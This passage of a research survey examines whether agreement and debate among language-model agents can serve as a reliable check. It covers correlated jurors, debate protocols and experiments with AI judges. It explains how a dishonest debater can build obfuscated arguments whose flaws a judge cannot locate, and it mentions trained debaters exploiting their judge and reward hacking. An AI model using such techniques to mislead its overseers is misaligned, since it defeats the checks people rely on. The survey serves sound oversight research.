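| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% | 0.7 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% | 0.7 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% | 0.3 |

An 8–1 vote was only a little more reliable than the panel's average verdict, and a 7–2 vote was less reliable than the average. The judges' level of agreement was still informative, even though they shared many of their errors.

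Agreement among copies of a model can also be informative. *LLMs as a Jury* found that a mixed panel gives more right answers than repeated samples from one model, but that the repeated samples can be better calibrated, meaning that their level of agreement more closely matches how often they are right. A developer could use their agreement to decide which results need a closer look, provided someone has first compared agreement with accuracy on similar questions.

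Shu's data on seven judges allow the same calculation before and after a debate. Among the 291 programs that stayed in the experiment throughout, the first vote gave 267 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones. The judges were unanimous on 107 of the right verdicts (40.1%) and 8 of the wrong ones (33.3%), so unanimity was 1.2 times as common among right verdicts. With so few wrong verdicts, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2. After three rounds, the judges were unanimous on 267 of 269 right verdicts and all 22 wrong ones, a factor of about 0.99. These ratios are also calculated from the counts that Shu reports.

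After the debate, the panel's verdict was right 92.4% of the time, slightly more often than before. Verdicts on which all seven judges agreed were also right 92.4% of the time, so unanimity no longer added any information. A system that accepts debated verdicts should therefore use the panel's measured accuracy as its confidence and ignore whether the judges were unanimous.

The 92.4% accuracy should also be interpreted carefully, because accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If 92% of the submitted programs were correct, a panel that approved everything would be right 92% of the time, but its approvals would have a likelihood ratio of 1. To know how much an approval should raise confidence, a developer has to measure separately how often the panel approves correct results and how often it approves incorrect ones.

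Disagreement before the debate was more useful on harder programs. The panel was right on 493 of all 600, but on only 64 of the 98 that split the judges 4–3. Such a split multiplied the odds that the verdict was right by 0.4. To use this signal, Shu let the result of a partial test run overrule the panel, but only when the vote was close. Before the debate, this rule raised accuracy on the 291 programs by 0.7 points without introducing an error. After the first exchange, it never overruled the panel. A version that ignored the margin slightly lowered accuracy at that stage, because only one in three of its reversals was right. Partial test suites miss bugs too, and once the judges all agreed, their votes could not be used to decide where to trust the tests over the panel.

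### Why agreement on an answer can be worth more than approval

Two reviewers who independently work out the same number give stronger evidence than two who both answer "yes", because reviewers who are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no question but may give different numbers.

Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and fail independently. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If they can only approve or reject, their matching verdicts are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94.1%. If they give open answers and spread their mistakes evenly over ten wrong values, matching answers are right 99.4% of the time. In the Helm data of Kim and colleagues, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. At that rate, matching answers would be right 96.4% of the time, and open answers would lose most of their advantage over approve-or-reject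 verdicts.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a threshold above which agreement guarantees a correct result. It defines agreement as the share of a model's answers that match its most common answer. If no single wrong answer makes up more than a fraction $1/L$ of all the wrong ones, the most common answer must be right whenever agreement exceeds $1/L$. For example, if no wrong answer makes up more than a third of the wrong ones, agreement above one third is enough. If only one wrong answer is possible, as in an acceptance step where the only choice is whether to approve, $L$ is 1 and no level of agreement can prove the answer right.

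A developer can measure $L$ only on questions with known answers and must then assume that new questions behave similarly. Instead of just approving the code for the invoicing function, each reviewer could count the days in ten sample periods, and the system could compare the counts. That would expose reviewers who make different mistakes. But leaving out the last day is an easy mistake, and two reviewers who both make it will produce ten matching wrong counts.

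### Does a consensus still carry the first votes?

If debate makes every agent give the same answer, the final votes are perfectly correlated and the panel has one effective vote. This does not imply that the panel is only as reliable as a single agent, as He and Yu (2026) point out in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*. They make this point even though the control system they propose for cloud infrastructure never counts agreement among models towards permission to act.

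They imagine five independent agents who are each wrong 30% of the time. The agents average their first votes and all adopt whichever answer has more than half. Every debate ends in unanimity, but a unanimous error requires at least three of the five to have started out wrong:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.3^{j}\,0.7^{5-j} = 0.163$$

If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, and then all adopt the majority answer, they will agree on a wrong answer 16.3% of the time. Their agreement therefore justifies more confidence than a single agent's answer, but only because most of them chose that answer independently. The final unanimity adds no further evidence.

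Adding a debate in effect turns a rule that requires unanimity into a majority rule, because after the averaging, three initial approvals out of five are enough to produce all five. At round 0, all five agents approve a wrong result only 0.24% of the time. After the averaging, they do so 16.3% of the time, but the panel also passes 83.7% of right results instead of 16.8%. The likelihood ratio of five approvals falls from 69 to 5.1, which is still higher than the 2.3 for a single agent's approval.

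He and Yu also model a gradual version, in which each agent moves part of the way towards the group's average in every round. If five agents start out independent, move halfway each time and contribute no new ideas, their five effective votes become 2 after one round, 1.25 after two and 1.06 after three. The group's average doesn't change, so it stays just as accurate while the number of effective votes falls. Batra and colleagues found barely more than one effective vote after debate, which shows that the final votes repeat one another, but this alone doesn't mean the consensus is poor.

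This defence of consensus depends on the agents having equal influence. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, random early swings can carry the group away from its initial majority, and agents who end in full agreement are only as accurate as one agent. The same is true if everyone follows one confident speaker. Shu's judges were closer to the averaging case, since the first exchange changed the majority's verdict on only two programs. But in Batra and colleagues' study, between 17% and 27% of split groups did not end on the initial majority's answer.

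The value of agreement also depends on independent first votes, which copies of one model do not provide. When thirty copies are worth about one and a half effective votes, the initial majority that a consensus preserves is barely better than a single opinion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls shared models the structural pathway to false consensus and conformity the dynamic one. Keeping the agents apart prevents conformity but does not fix the problem of shared models.

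### Many jurors with the same evidence

Even agents who reason independently usually work from the same material. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examined how this affects Condorcet's theorem. They modeled the situation as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. Condorcet's independence condition requires the true state of the world, such as the defendant's guilt, to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the evidence is a later common cause, because guilt or innocence influences the jurors only through the evidence. The same is true of many expert panels.

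Jurors who share the same evidence may be independent given that evidence, but not given the truth, because if the evidence is misleading, it misleads them all. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is normally below 100%.

Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in 90% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the time, because a juror who misreads misleading evidence reaches the right verdict by accident. A majority of three jurors is right 81.7% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 88.4% of the time. A majority of a thousand jurors would almost always read the evidence correctly but would still be right only 90% of the time.

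Dietrich and List's second result follows from the same limit. They show that if "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% confidence and even a perfect reading of the evidence supports only 90%, no jury of any size can meet the standard. An acceptance step has the same problem if it requires more certainty than the reviewers' material can support. Suppose a coordinating agent summarises the invoicing specification for the reviewers and omits the sentence that says to count both the first and the last day. The reviewers then have no reason to object to a function that returns four, and adding twenty more reviewers would not help.

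Agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among Dietrich and List's jurors. The jurors all see the same evidence but make independent mistakes in interpreting it, which a large vote removes. Copies given the same evidence tend to misread it in the same way.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through one shared internal representation. Unless that representation determines the correct answer, adding agents cannot eliminate all errors, and no statistic computed from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Comparing the agents can reveal how their biases differ, but not the bias they share. Real models do not share everything, and agreement among Kohli's judges was somewhat informative. But a developer who tunes a panel until its members agree may remove only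 their individual differences and leave their shared bias in place.

The same objection has changed how theorists regard Condorcet's result. *Jury theorems*, a later chapter, rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, concluding that it is false in almost all real applications and not even a helpful approximation.

### Can a witness who depends on another add anything?

Asking another copy of a model can catch a random slip, but it is little help in detecting an error that the model makes consistently. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports are true. The second copy can reveal a misprint in the first, but it will repeat any mistake the reporter made.

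Dependence is usually less complete than it is between identical newspapers, and philosophers disagree about these partial cases. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticises the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree and side with the larger group. His argument relies on the premise that someone whose opinion depends on another's adds no further support. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects this premise, which he calls the non-independence principle. He argues that it is not true in general, because Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption and the supporting examples are unconvincing. Coady thinks the point also matters for rumours, which people mostly repeat at second hand.

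Probability theory shows exactly what is at stake. If A approves a result and B then approves it after reading A's review, the ratio for both approvals is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{right})}{P(A \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{right})}{P(B \mid A, \text{wrong})}$$

The second fraction measures how much B's agreement adds. If B approves whatever A approves, the fraction equals 1 and B's agreement adds nothing. Suppose instead that B rereads the code but is strongly inclined to agree, and endorses 95% of A's correct approvals and 70% of A's mistaken ones. The second fraction is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. If A's ratio is 4, A's approval raises confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, and B's agreement raises it to 84.4%. An independent reviewer as good as A would have raised it to 94.1%.

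B's agreement can therefore raise confidence even when B depends on A, as long as B is more likely to agree when A is right than when A is wrong. B may do this without looking at the code, by following only reviewers who tend to be reliable on that kind of question. The principle holds for a pure echo, but debating models do not always just echo each other. Zhao and colleagues found that correct explanations persuaded two small models more than wrong ones did. If wrong arguments happen to be more persuasive, the fraction falls below 1, and B's agreement should lower confidence.

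To tell whether an agent's agreement is independent evidence, a system needs to know what that agent would have said alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a counterfactual test of whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing its neighbours' messages. Saving each agent's answer from round 0, before it sees those messages, provides most of the information needed for the test with almost no overhead.

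### Is consensus among correlated models weak evidence?

Chang and Chang (2026) make a much stronger claim in *TRACE*, which proposes a standard record of the claims, evidence and objections behind an AI system's decisions. They hold that agreement among language models is close to uninformative unless new, audited evidence accompanies it. Their scheme bases confidence on the ledger, a list of the evidence that the debate brought up and that passed an audit, and on how the agents' beliefs changed as the list grew.

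Chang and Chang rely mainly on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If agents start from the same prior beliefs and honestly exchange their probabilities until these are common knowledge, they must end up agreeing. Such agents agree whether or not the claim is true, so their agreement is no evidence for it. Chang and Chang treat language models trained on overlapping text as roughly sharing a prior. They call this a modelling assumption, not a theorem, and report no experiment that tests it.

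The agents in Aumann's theorem always agree eventually, so the fact that they agree is uninformative, but the probability they agree on still reflects whatever evidence they exchanged. A reader therefore has good reason to believe a claim if they settle on 95% and to reject it if they settle on 5%.

The two measured panels fit this narrower reading. Unanimity after Shu's debate had a factor of 0.99, which is as uninformative as Chang and Chang predict, though the verdict was still right 92.4% of the time. Kohli's judges were strongly correlated, yet their unanimity had a factor of 3.9 because they had voted separately. Correlation alone therefore makes agreement weaker evidence, but not worthless. The claim that unanimity is uninformative is best supported when agents have seen one another's answers before agreeing, and so far mainly on fairly easy programs.

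The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test can be used to decide when to stop a debate. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive pieces of evidence until the product crosses a threshold. With a 5% tolerance for each kind of error, the threshold for acceptance is $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The test assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given whether the result is correct. If a system counted a reviewer's unchanged approval again in every round, a ratio of 4 would become 16 and then 64, and the system would accept the result in the third round based on a single judgement.

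### What can a debate add without new evidence?

Instances A, B and C all had the code for the invoicing function and the specification. C based its objection only on these, working through one week from Monday to Friday. A perfect reasoner would not have needed the objection, because the bug follows from the two documents, but A and B had made a faulty inference, so the objection should change their minds.

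In Dietrich and List's terms, such a debate can raise the share of jurors who read the evidence correctly, but not the chance that the evidence points to the right answer. In the illustration above, a single juror was right 74% of the time. A debate that removed every misreading would raise that to 90%, a gain of 16 points, because the evidence pointed to the right answer 90% of the time. Going higher would require information the jurors did not have, such as another document or a measurement.

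Results on tasks that contain all their evidence suggest that this kind of gain can be large. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, the characters' statements determine the solution. The agents solved far more puzzles after discussing them, though the extra time spent on each character may explain part of the gain.

Chang and Chang make a similar point about knowledge that a model has but doesn't bring up. Their example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them score higher in mathematics. A model asked about this popular idea once will tend to elaborate on it. A second instance told to find faults may object that richer families pay for lessons and also help with homework, or that good mathematics pupils are more likely to take up music. The first instance could have produced both objections, but the debate changes which parts of its knowledge get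 into the discussion. The example is an illustration, not a measured result, and Chang and Chang add that such an exchange can improve a proposal but cannot certify it.

Chang and Chang also propose a measure of whether agents changed their beliefs for good reasons. The warranted convergence ratio is the share of all movement in the agents' beliefs that happened in turns when new audited evidence entered the ledger. If the group's confidence rises from 50% to 70% as an agent cites a relevant document, and then from 70% to 90% while the agents merely endorse one another, the ratio is 0.5. The other half counts towards what they call a sycophancy index.

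How this measure treats C depends on what it counts as evidence. If it counts only outside facts, it classifies A and B's change of mind after seeing the worked example as sycophancy, even though a debate should produce exactly that kind of change. To avoid this, the measure would also have to count corrected reasoning steps as evidence. This is reasonable because, unlike a bare vote from C, the example lets anyone who receives it recount the five days without trusting C.

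## Does arguing opposite sides before a judge give a stronger guarantee?

C's worked example can correct the other reviewers only if C keeps defending it and somebody recounts the five days. Adversarial debate tries to ensure both by assigning sides and using a separate judge, whereas consensus debate ensures neither.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this arrangement as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between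 settings.

### How a debate narrows a dispute to one step

Suppose debater A claims that 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6, 1 and 8 add up to 41, when the true total is 40. Debater B disputes this, so A must split the claim into a claim about each half of the list, and B chooses which one to challenge. They repeat this until a single number remains.

| A's claim | How A splits it | What B challenges |
|---|---|---|
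| All eight numbers add up to 41 | 22 + 19 | 22 |
| 3, 7, 2 and 9 add up to 22 | 10 + 12 | 12 |
| 2 and 9 add up to 12 | 2 + 10 | 10 |
| The fourth number is 10 | – | The judge looks |

The judge looks at the fourth number, finds a 9 and rules against A. Before that, the judge only has to check that A's parts add up to A's totals, such as 22 + 19 = 41. Each challenge halves the list, so three challenges are enough for eight numbers and twenty for a million. If A had claimed 40, the last number would have matched whichever halves B challenged.

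The verdict depends on that one look at the list, so the debate reaches the error only if B can tell which half is wrong. If B challenges the 19 instead of the 22, A can split it honestly, the last number matches the list, and the false total stands. If both debaters believe that the total is 41, B has nothing to challenge and nobody looks at the list. Requiring B to always challenge something would hardly help, because B would have to guess at each split and would reach the misstated number only one time in eight, or about one time in a million if the list had a million numbers.

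### What the complexity theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question (like $n^2$, not $2^n$). Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent proposes a solution and the program only has to check it, together they can solve the problems in the larger class NP.

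A debate goes further because each side can answer the other. A can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, A has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever B replies, A has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, no judge could test all the numbers below $2^{100}$ to count the primes among them, but a debate that halves the disputed range with each challenge would need about a hundred challenges, after which the judge would test a single number.

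The theorem assumes that debaters with unlimited computing power play optimally and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final statement. Irving and colleagues call such results only analogies and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They add that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be false. For example, two agents can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. The paper's experiment met this condition. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and neither could invent a pixel. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

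The theory also holds that agents trained on many such games, with a reward for winning, should learn to give honest answers. A system can then use their answers without running a debate. A developer who tells two instances to argue over a patch uses the debate format without this training. No reward depends on who wins, so nothing has pushed either instance towards optimal play.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

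*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The team fixed several ways to cheat. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop a debater from shifting the meaning of a vague statement. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

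One of their illustrations, slightly adapted here, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be too hard to factor. A fast test proves it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater insists it is prime and offers two subclaims: the number has no prime factor below some value $X$, and it has none between $X$ and its square root. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false. But to say which one, it would have to know whether the number has a prime factor below $X$, and a debater that could keep answering that question for smaller and smaller ranges could factor the number.

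Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest proof looks different from the dishonest one. In physics, however, they could construct obfuscated arguments that resembled honest ones for every question they were studying. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds natural, is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and is about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false assumptions from which it can argue for almost anything.

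When a long argument contains a flaw that the honest debater can't locate, the judge sees one debater say that a flaw is very unlikely and the other insist that there must be one somewhere. The judge sees the same thing when a dishonest debater attacks a sound but complicated argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, since nearly every step is correct in both cases. If one step in a thousand is wrong, an opponent that picks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many.

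This can happen without any dishonesty. In the "false consensus" in Google's AI co-mathematician, repeated revision hid an error from the reviewers, which leaves a judge with much the same kind of argument.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the defender write out the entire argument. The opponent reads it and names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step is written out, the opponent no longer has to guess which half contains the flaw. The paper proves that the honest side can win with little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument.

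People's judgements differ, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. It estimates that three quarters of people would agree with that decision. If the opponent objects at this step, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

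In this version, the number of judgements grows with $K^2$, where $K$ is a constant that measures how sensitive the argument is. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K$ points. Even a robust argument can require many judgements. With $K = 1$ and the constants printed in the protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples of the disputed step. These constants are meant for the proof, not for practical use, and a computer-verified version of the proof uses different ones.

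The approach needs an argument that a patient human could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why a model sometimes cannot produce one. The model may solve a problem in a few steps it can follow, while the version a human could judge is far too long for it to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

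They also describe how to use the method after training, when no human takes part. The system accepts the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw. This is an acceptance step in which the second model's silence counts as approval. If both models make the same mistake, the system accepts the result even though nobody has checked the faulty step.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

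In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the opponent an easier task. The defender, called the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

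This defeats the argument about RSA-2048. The estimator can give each of the two subclaims a probability of 50%. The prover needs both to be true, so at these odds it has not shown that the number is prime. To challenge an estimate, the prover would have to know which side of $X$ the factor is on, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater therefore loses because neither side can find the flaw, which is what protected it in the older protocol.

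Some sound arguments lose for the same reason. Suppose a correct proof needs a hundred subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the subclaims were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be only 37%, and the prover may be unable to show that 99% is too low. The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. For a large change to a program, a prover could meet this requirement with many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

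An honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can solve the argument's parts. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even without stability, using a comparable amount of computing. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. An acceptance step based on it would therefore withhold some good sub-results, which is usually less harmful than passing on bad ones. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability.

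### Do real judges become more accurate?

Experiments with language models have given mixed results since 2024. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known early studies. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters and found that debate was not consistently more accurate than asking the judge directly. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. The second setting is closer to an acceptance step, where the judge can normally read the sub-result.

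Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues required the instances to keep to a consistent line of reasoning because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards a shared position, in which case the judge would hear the same opinion twice.

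The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. When one person read one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The gain is unlikely to be chance, but with 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Initial accuracy was low because the researchers had picked participants so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. In consultancy, where people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

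Groups of people did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts in a vote that gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Debate did not generally help the language models that served as judges, which made more than 75,000 decisions in over 40 experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions before and after debate for the five commercial models. For the last two columns, the prompt first gave the judge a general belief about the topic, which was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

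| Judge | Before | After | Before, with belief | After, with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant: the gains for GPT-5.2 without an added belief, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with an added belief. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

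Neither condition cleanly tests whether debate can inform an AI judge. Without the added belief, most judges already knew the answers and had little to learn from the debate. With it, they had instructions to argue from an assigned viewpoint but also to revise it for good reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following its prompt. Carro and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their results still give developers no reason to expect debate to make an AI judge more accurate on questions like these.

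Adding more judges brought back the problems of consensus. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 instances that had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the judges conferred. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Panels of seven judges from different models gained six points from discussion, but these judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

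### When does a critic help a judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a format that resembles code review. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another instance of the same model, decides for itself whether to agree and explains why. A weaker model reads both and judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is again consultancy, which here means that a proposer defends its solution without a critic.

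The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also read transcripts to see how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge verified, without critic | Judge verified, with critic |
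|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, though the gain in the first fell by half, to 7.3 points, with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge did, and the judge kept doing its own checks. Most of the improvement came from identifying wrong solutions. Judges in these pairings approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, without rejecting many more right ones. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the judge had a critique to read, it checked less often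 and summarised the two opinions instead of testing them.

With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis. It fits Shu's judges, who followed even random votes.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, a judge that saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, debate works because the exchange narrows the dispute to one step, but here a single independent critique gave the whole benefit. A visible solution to a coding problem may be short enough for a critic to go straight to the flaw. If so, the result is little evidence about arguments too long for the judge to read.

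### Competing to win when the task is to find an error

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied error detection, the task closest to an acceptance step. The models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. Different models missed different errors, so a perfect combination of two models would in theory have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's mistakes.

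In tests by Chen and colleagues, competitive debate did worse than the stronger model working alone for four of six pairs of models. Its F2 score, which gives most weight to catching all the errors, was 14 to 45 points lower. Debaters misstated the requirements of the task and made overconfident claims. Where there was a judge, it was the same model as one of the debaters. Consensus debate scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger one tended to give up correct objections. A cooperative version, in which the debaters had to add missing evidence and admit each other's good points, was the only one with a higher average score than the stronger single model.

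Chen and colleagues also argue from game theory that competition alone guarantees nothing. They model the debate as cheap talk, in which sending a message does not itself lower a debater's payoff. If the judge ignores the debaters, neither can improve its chance of winning by being informative, and if neither is informative, the judge is right to ignore them. This outcome is stable and leaves the judge exactly as accurate as it would be without the debate.

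This does not contradict the theorem of Irving and colleagues, because their judge can check the last statement, while the judge in Chen and colleagues' model cannot verify what the debaters say. In the example of the eight numbers, the judge can open the list to check "the fourth number is 10", so that statement is not cheap talk. Chen and colleagues also prove that cooperative debate is at least as good as consensus debate, which is at least as good as competition. That ranking partly follows from their definitions, which assume the worst stable outcome for competition and the best one for the other two.

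### When one model plays every part

The defender, the opponent and the judge in a multi-agent system may all be instances of one model. Debate theory allows identical debaters. Irving and colleagues expected agents to train against themselves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Cross-examination uses copies to expose lies, because separate copies of a lying debater must give matching answers without being able to coordinate, like suspects questioned in different rooms. But if the model is sincerely mistaken, its copies will repeat the mistake and appear consistent.

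The format still has some value. An instance told to attack cannot drop its objection just because others disagree, as C could in the consensus debate. Narrowing the dispute also helps with occasional slips, since a model that loses track in a long function may well count five days correctly.

The guarantee is harder to maintain because the proofs treat the judge's answers as correct. With a human judge, they show that a debate can reach the verdict people would reach after checking everything carefully. If the judge is another instance of the model, they show at most that the model would approve each step if it checked carefully, which catches careless slips but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

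Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis that the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong results also suggests that debate should add little when both are the same model, unless the critic has more time, more information or better tools. They did not test this case, since the debater was stronger than the judge in all their pairings. The best direct evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found, according to Carro and colleagues, that debate can lower accuracy when the judge and debaters are the same model.

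A rough calculation shows that the benefit of debate depends heavily on how often the opponent shares the defender's mistakes. The earlier twenty-step chain succeeds 36% of the time without any check. The calculation assumes that the opponent exposes a wrong step whenever it would have got that step right itself, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the system repairs every exposed error. If the opponent's errors are independent of the defender's, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. At the error correlation of 0.68 that *LLMs as a Jury* found among repeated samples from one model, the opponent would share 70% of the defender's mistakes, and the chain would succeed only 49% of the time. An opponent told to look for faults may expose more errors than this, because it also looks for those it would have made if it had only answered the question. But a real judge also makes mistakes, and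 a judge from the same model will tend to make them on the same steps.

Training might improve how the models debate. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of models trained through debate. In one, the training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Even with such training, debate still needs a judge that can recognise the right answer at the last step.

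In the invoicing example, a well-played debate would narrow the dispute to the specification's rule on which days to count and one sample week. Almost any person could then settle it, as could a program that runs the function once. An instance of the same model could too, but only if it did not also leave out the last day when counting.

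## What has to be added for a debate to count as a check?

A debate can narrow the dispute over the invoicing function to one sample week, but something still has to count the days correctly. Developers have tried to make debate more reliable by changing how the agents start, what each one reads and what decides the outcome. Some of these changes rely entirely on the models' judgement, while others bring in outside evidence.

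### Varied first answers and calibrated confidence

A debate is more likely to end with the right answer if at least one agent starts with it. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled ten answers to each question instead of five, then picked five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

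Zhu and colleagues also had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Du and colleagues found that models do this badly without training. Zhu's team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of output, to train agents to be confident only when right and to consider their peers' confidence.

They prove that debate then improves accuracy on average, provided that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. In the earlier counting example, an agent with a tally of 3 to 2 in favour of the right answer read two equally reliable peers, and its chance of being right stayed at 0.6 on average. Suppose that right answers now come with enough confidence to count double. The agent's chance becomes 7/9 if both peers are right, 5/8 if one is and 3/7 if neither is. The average rises to

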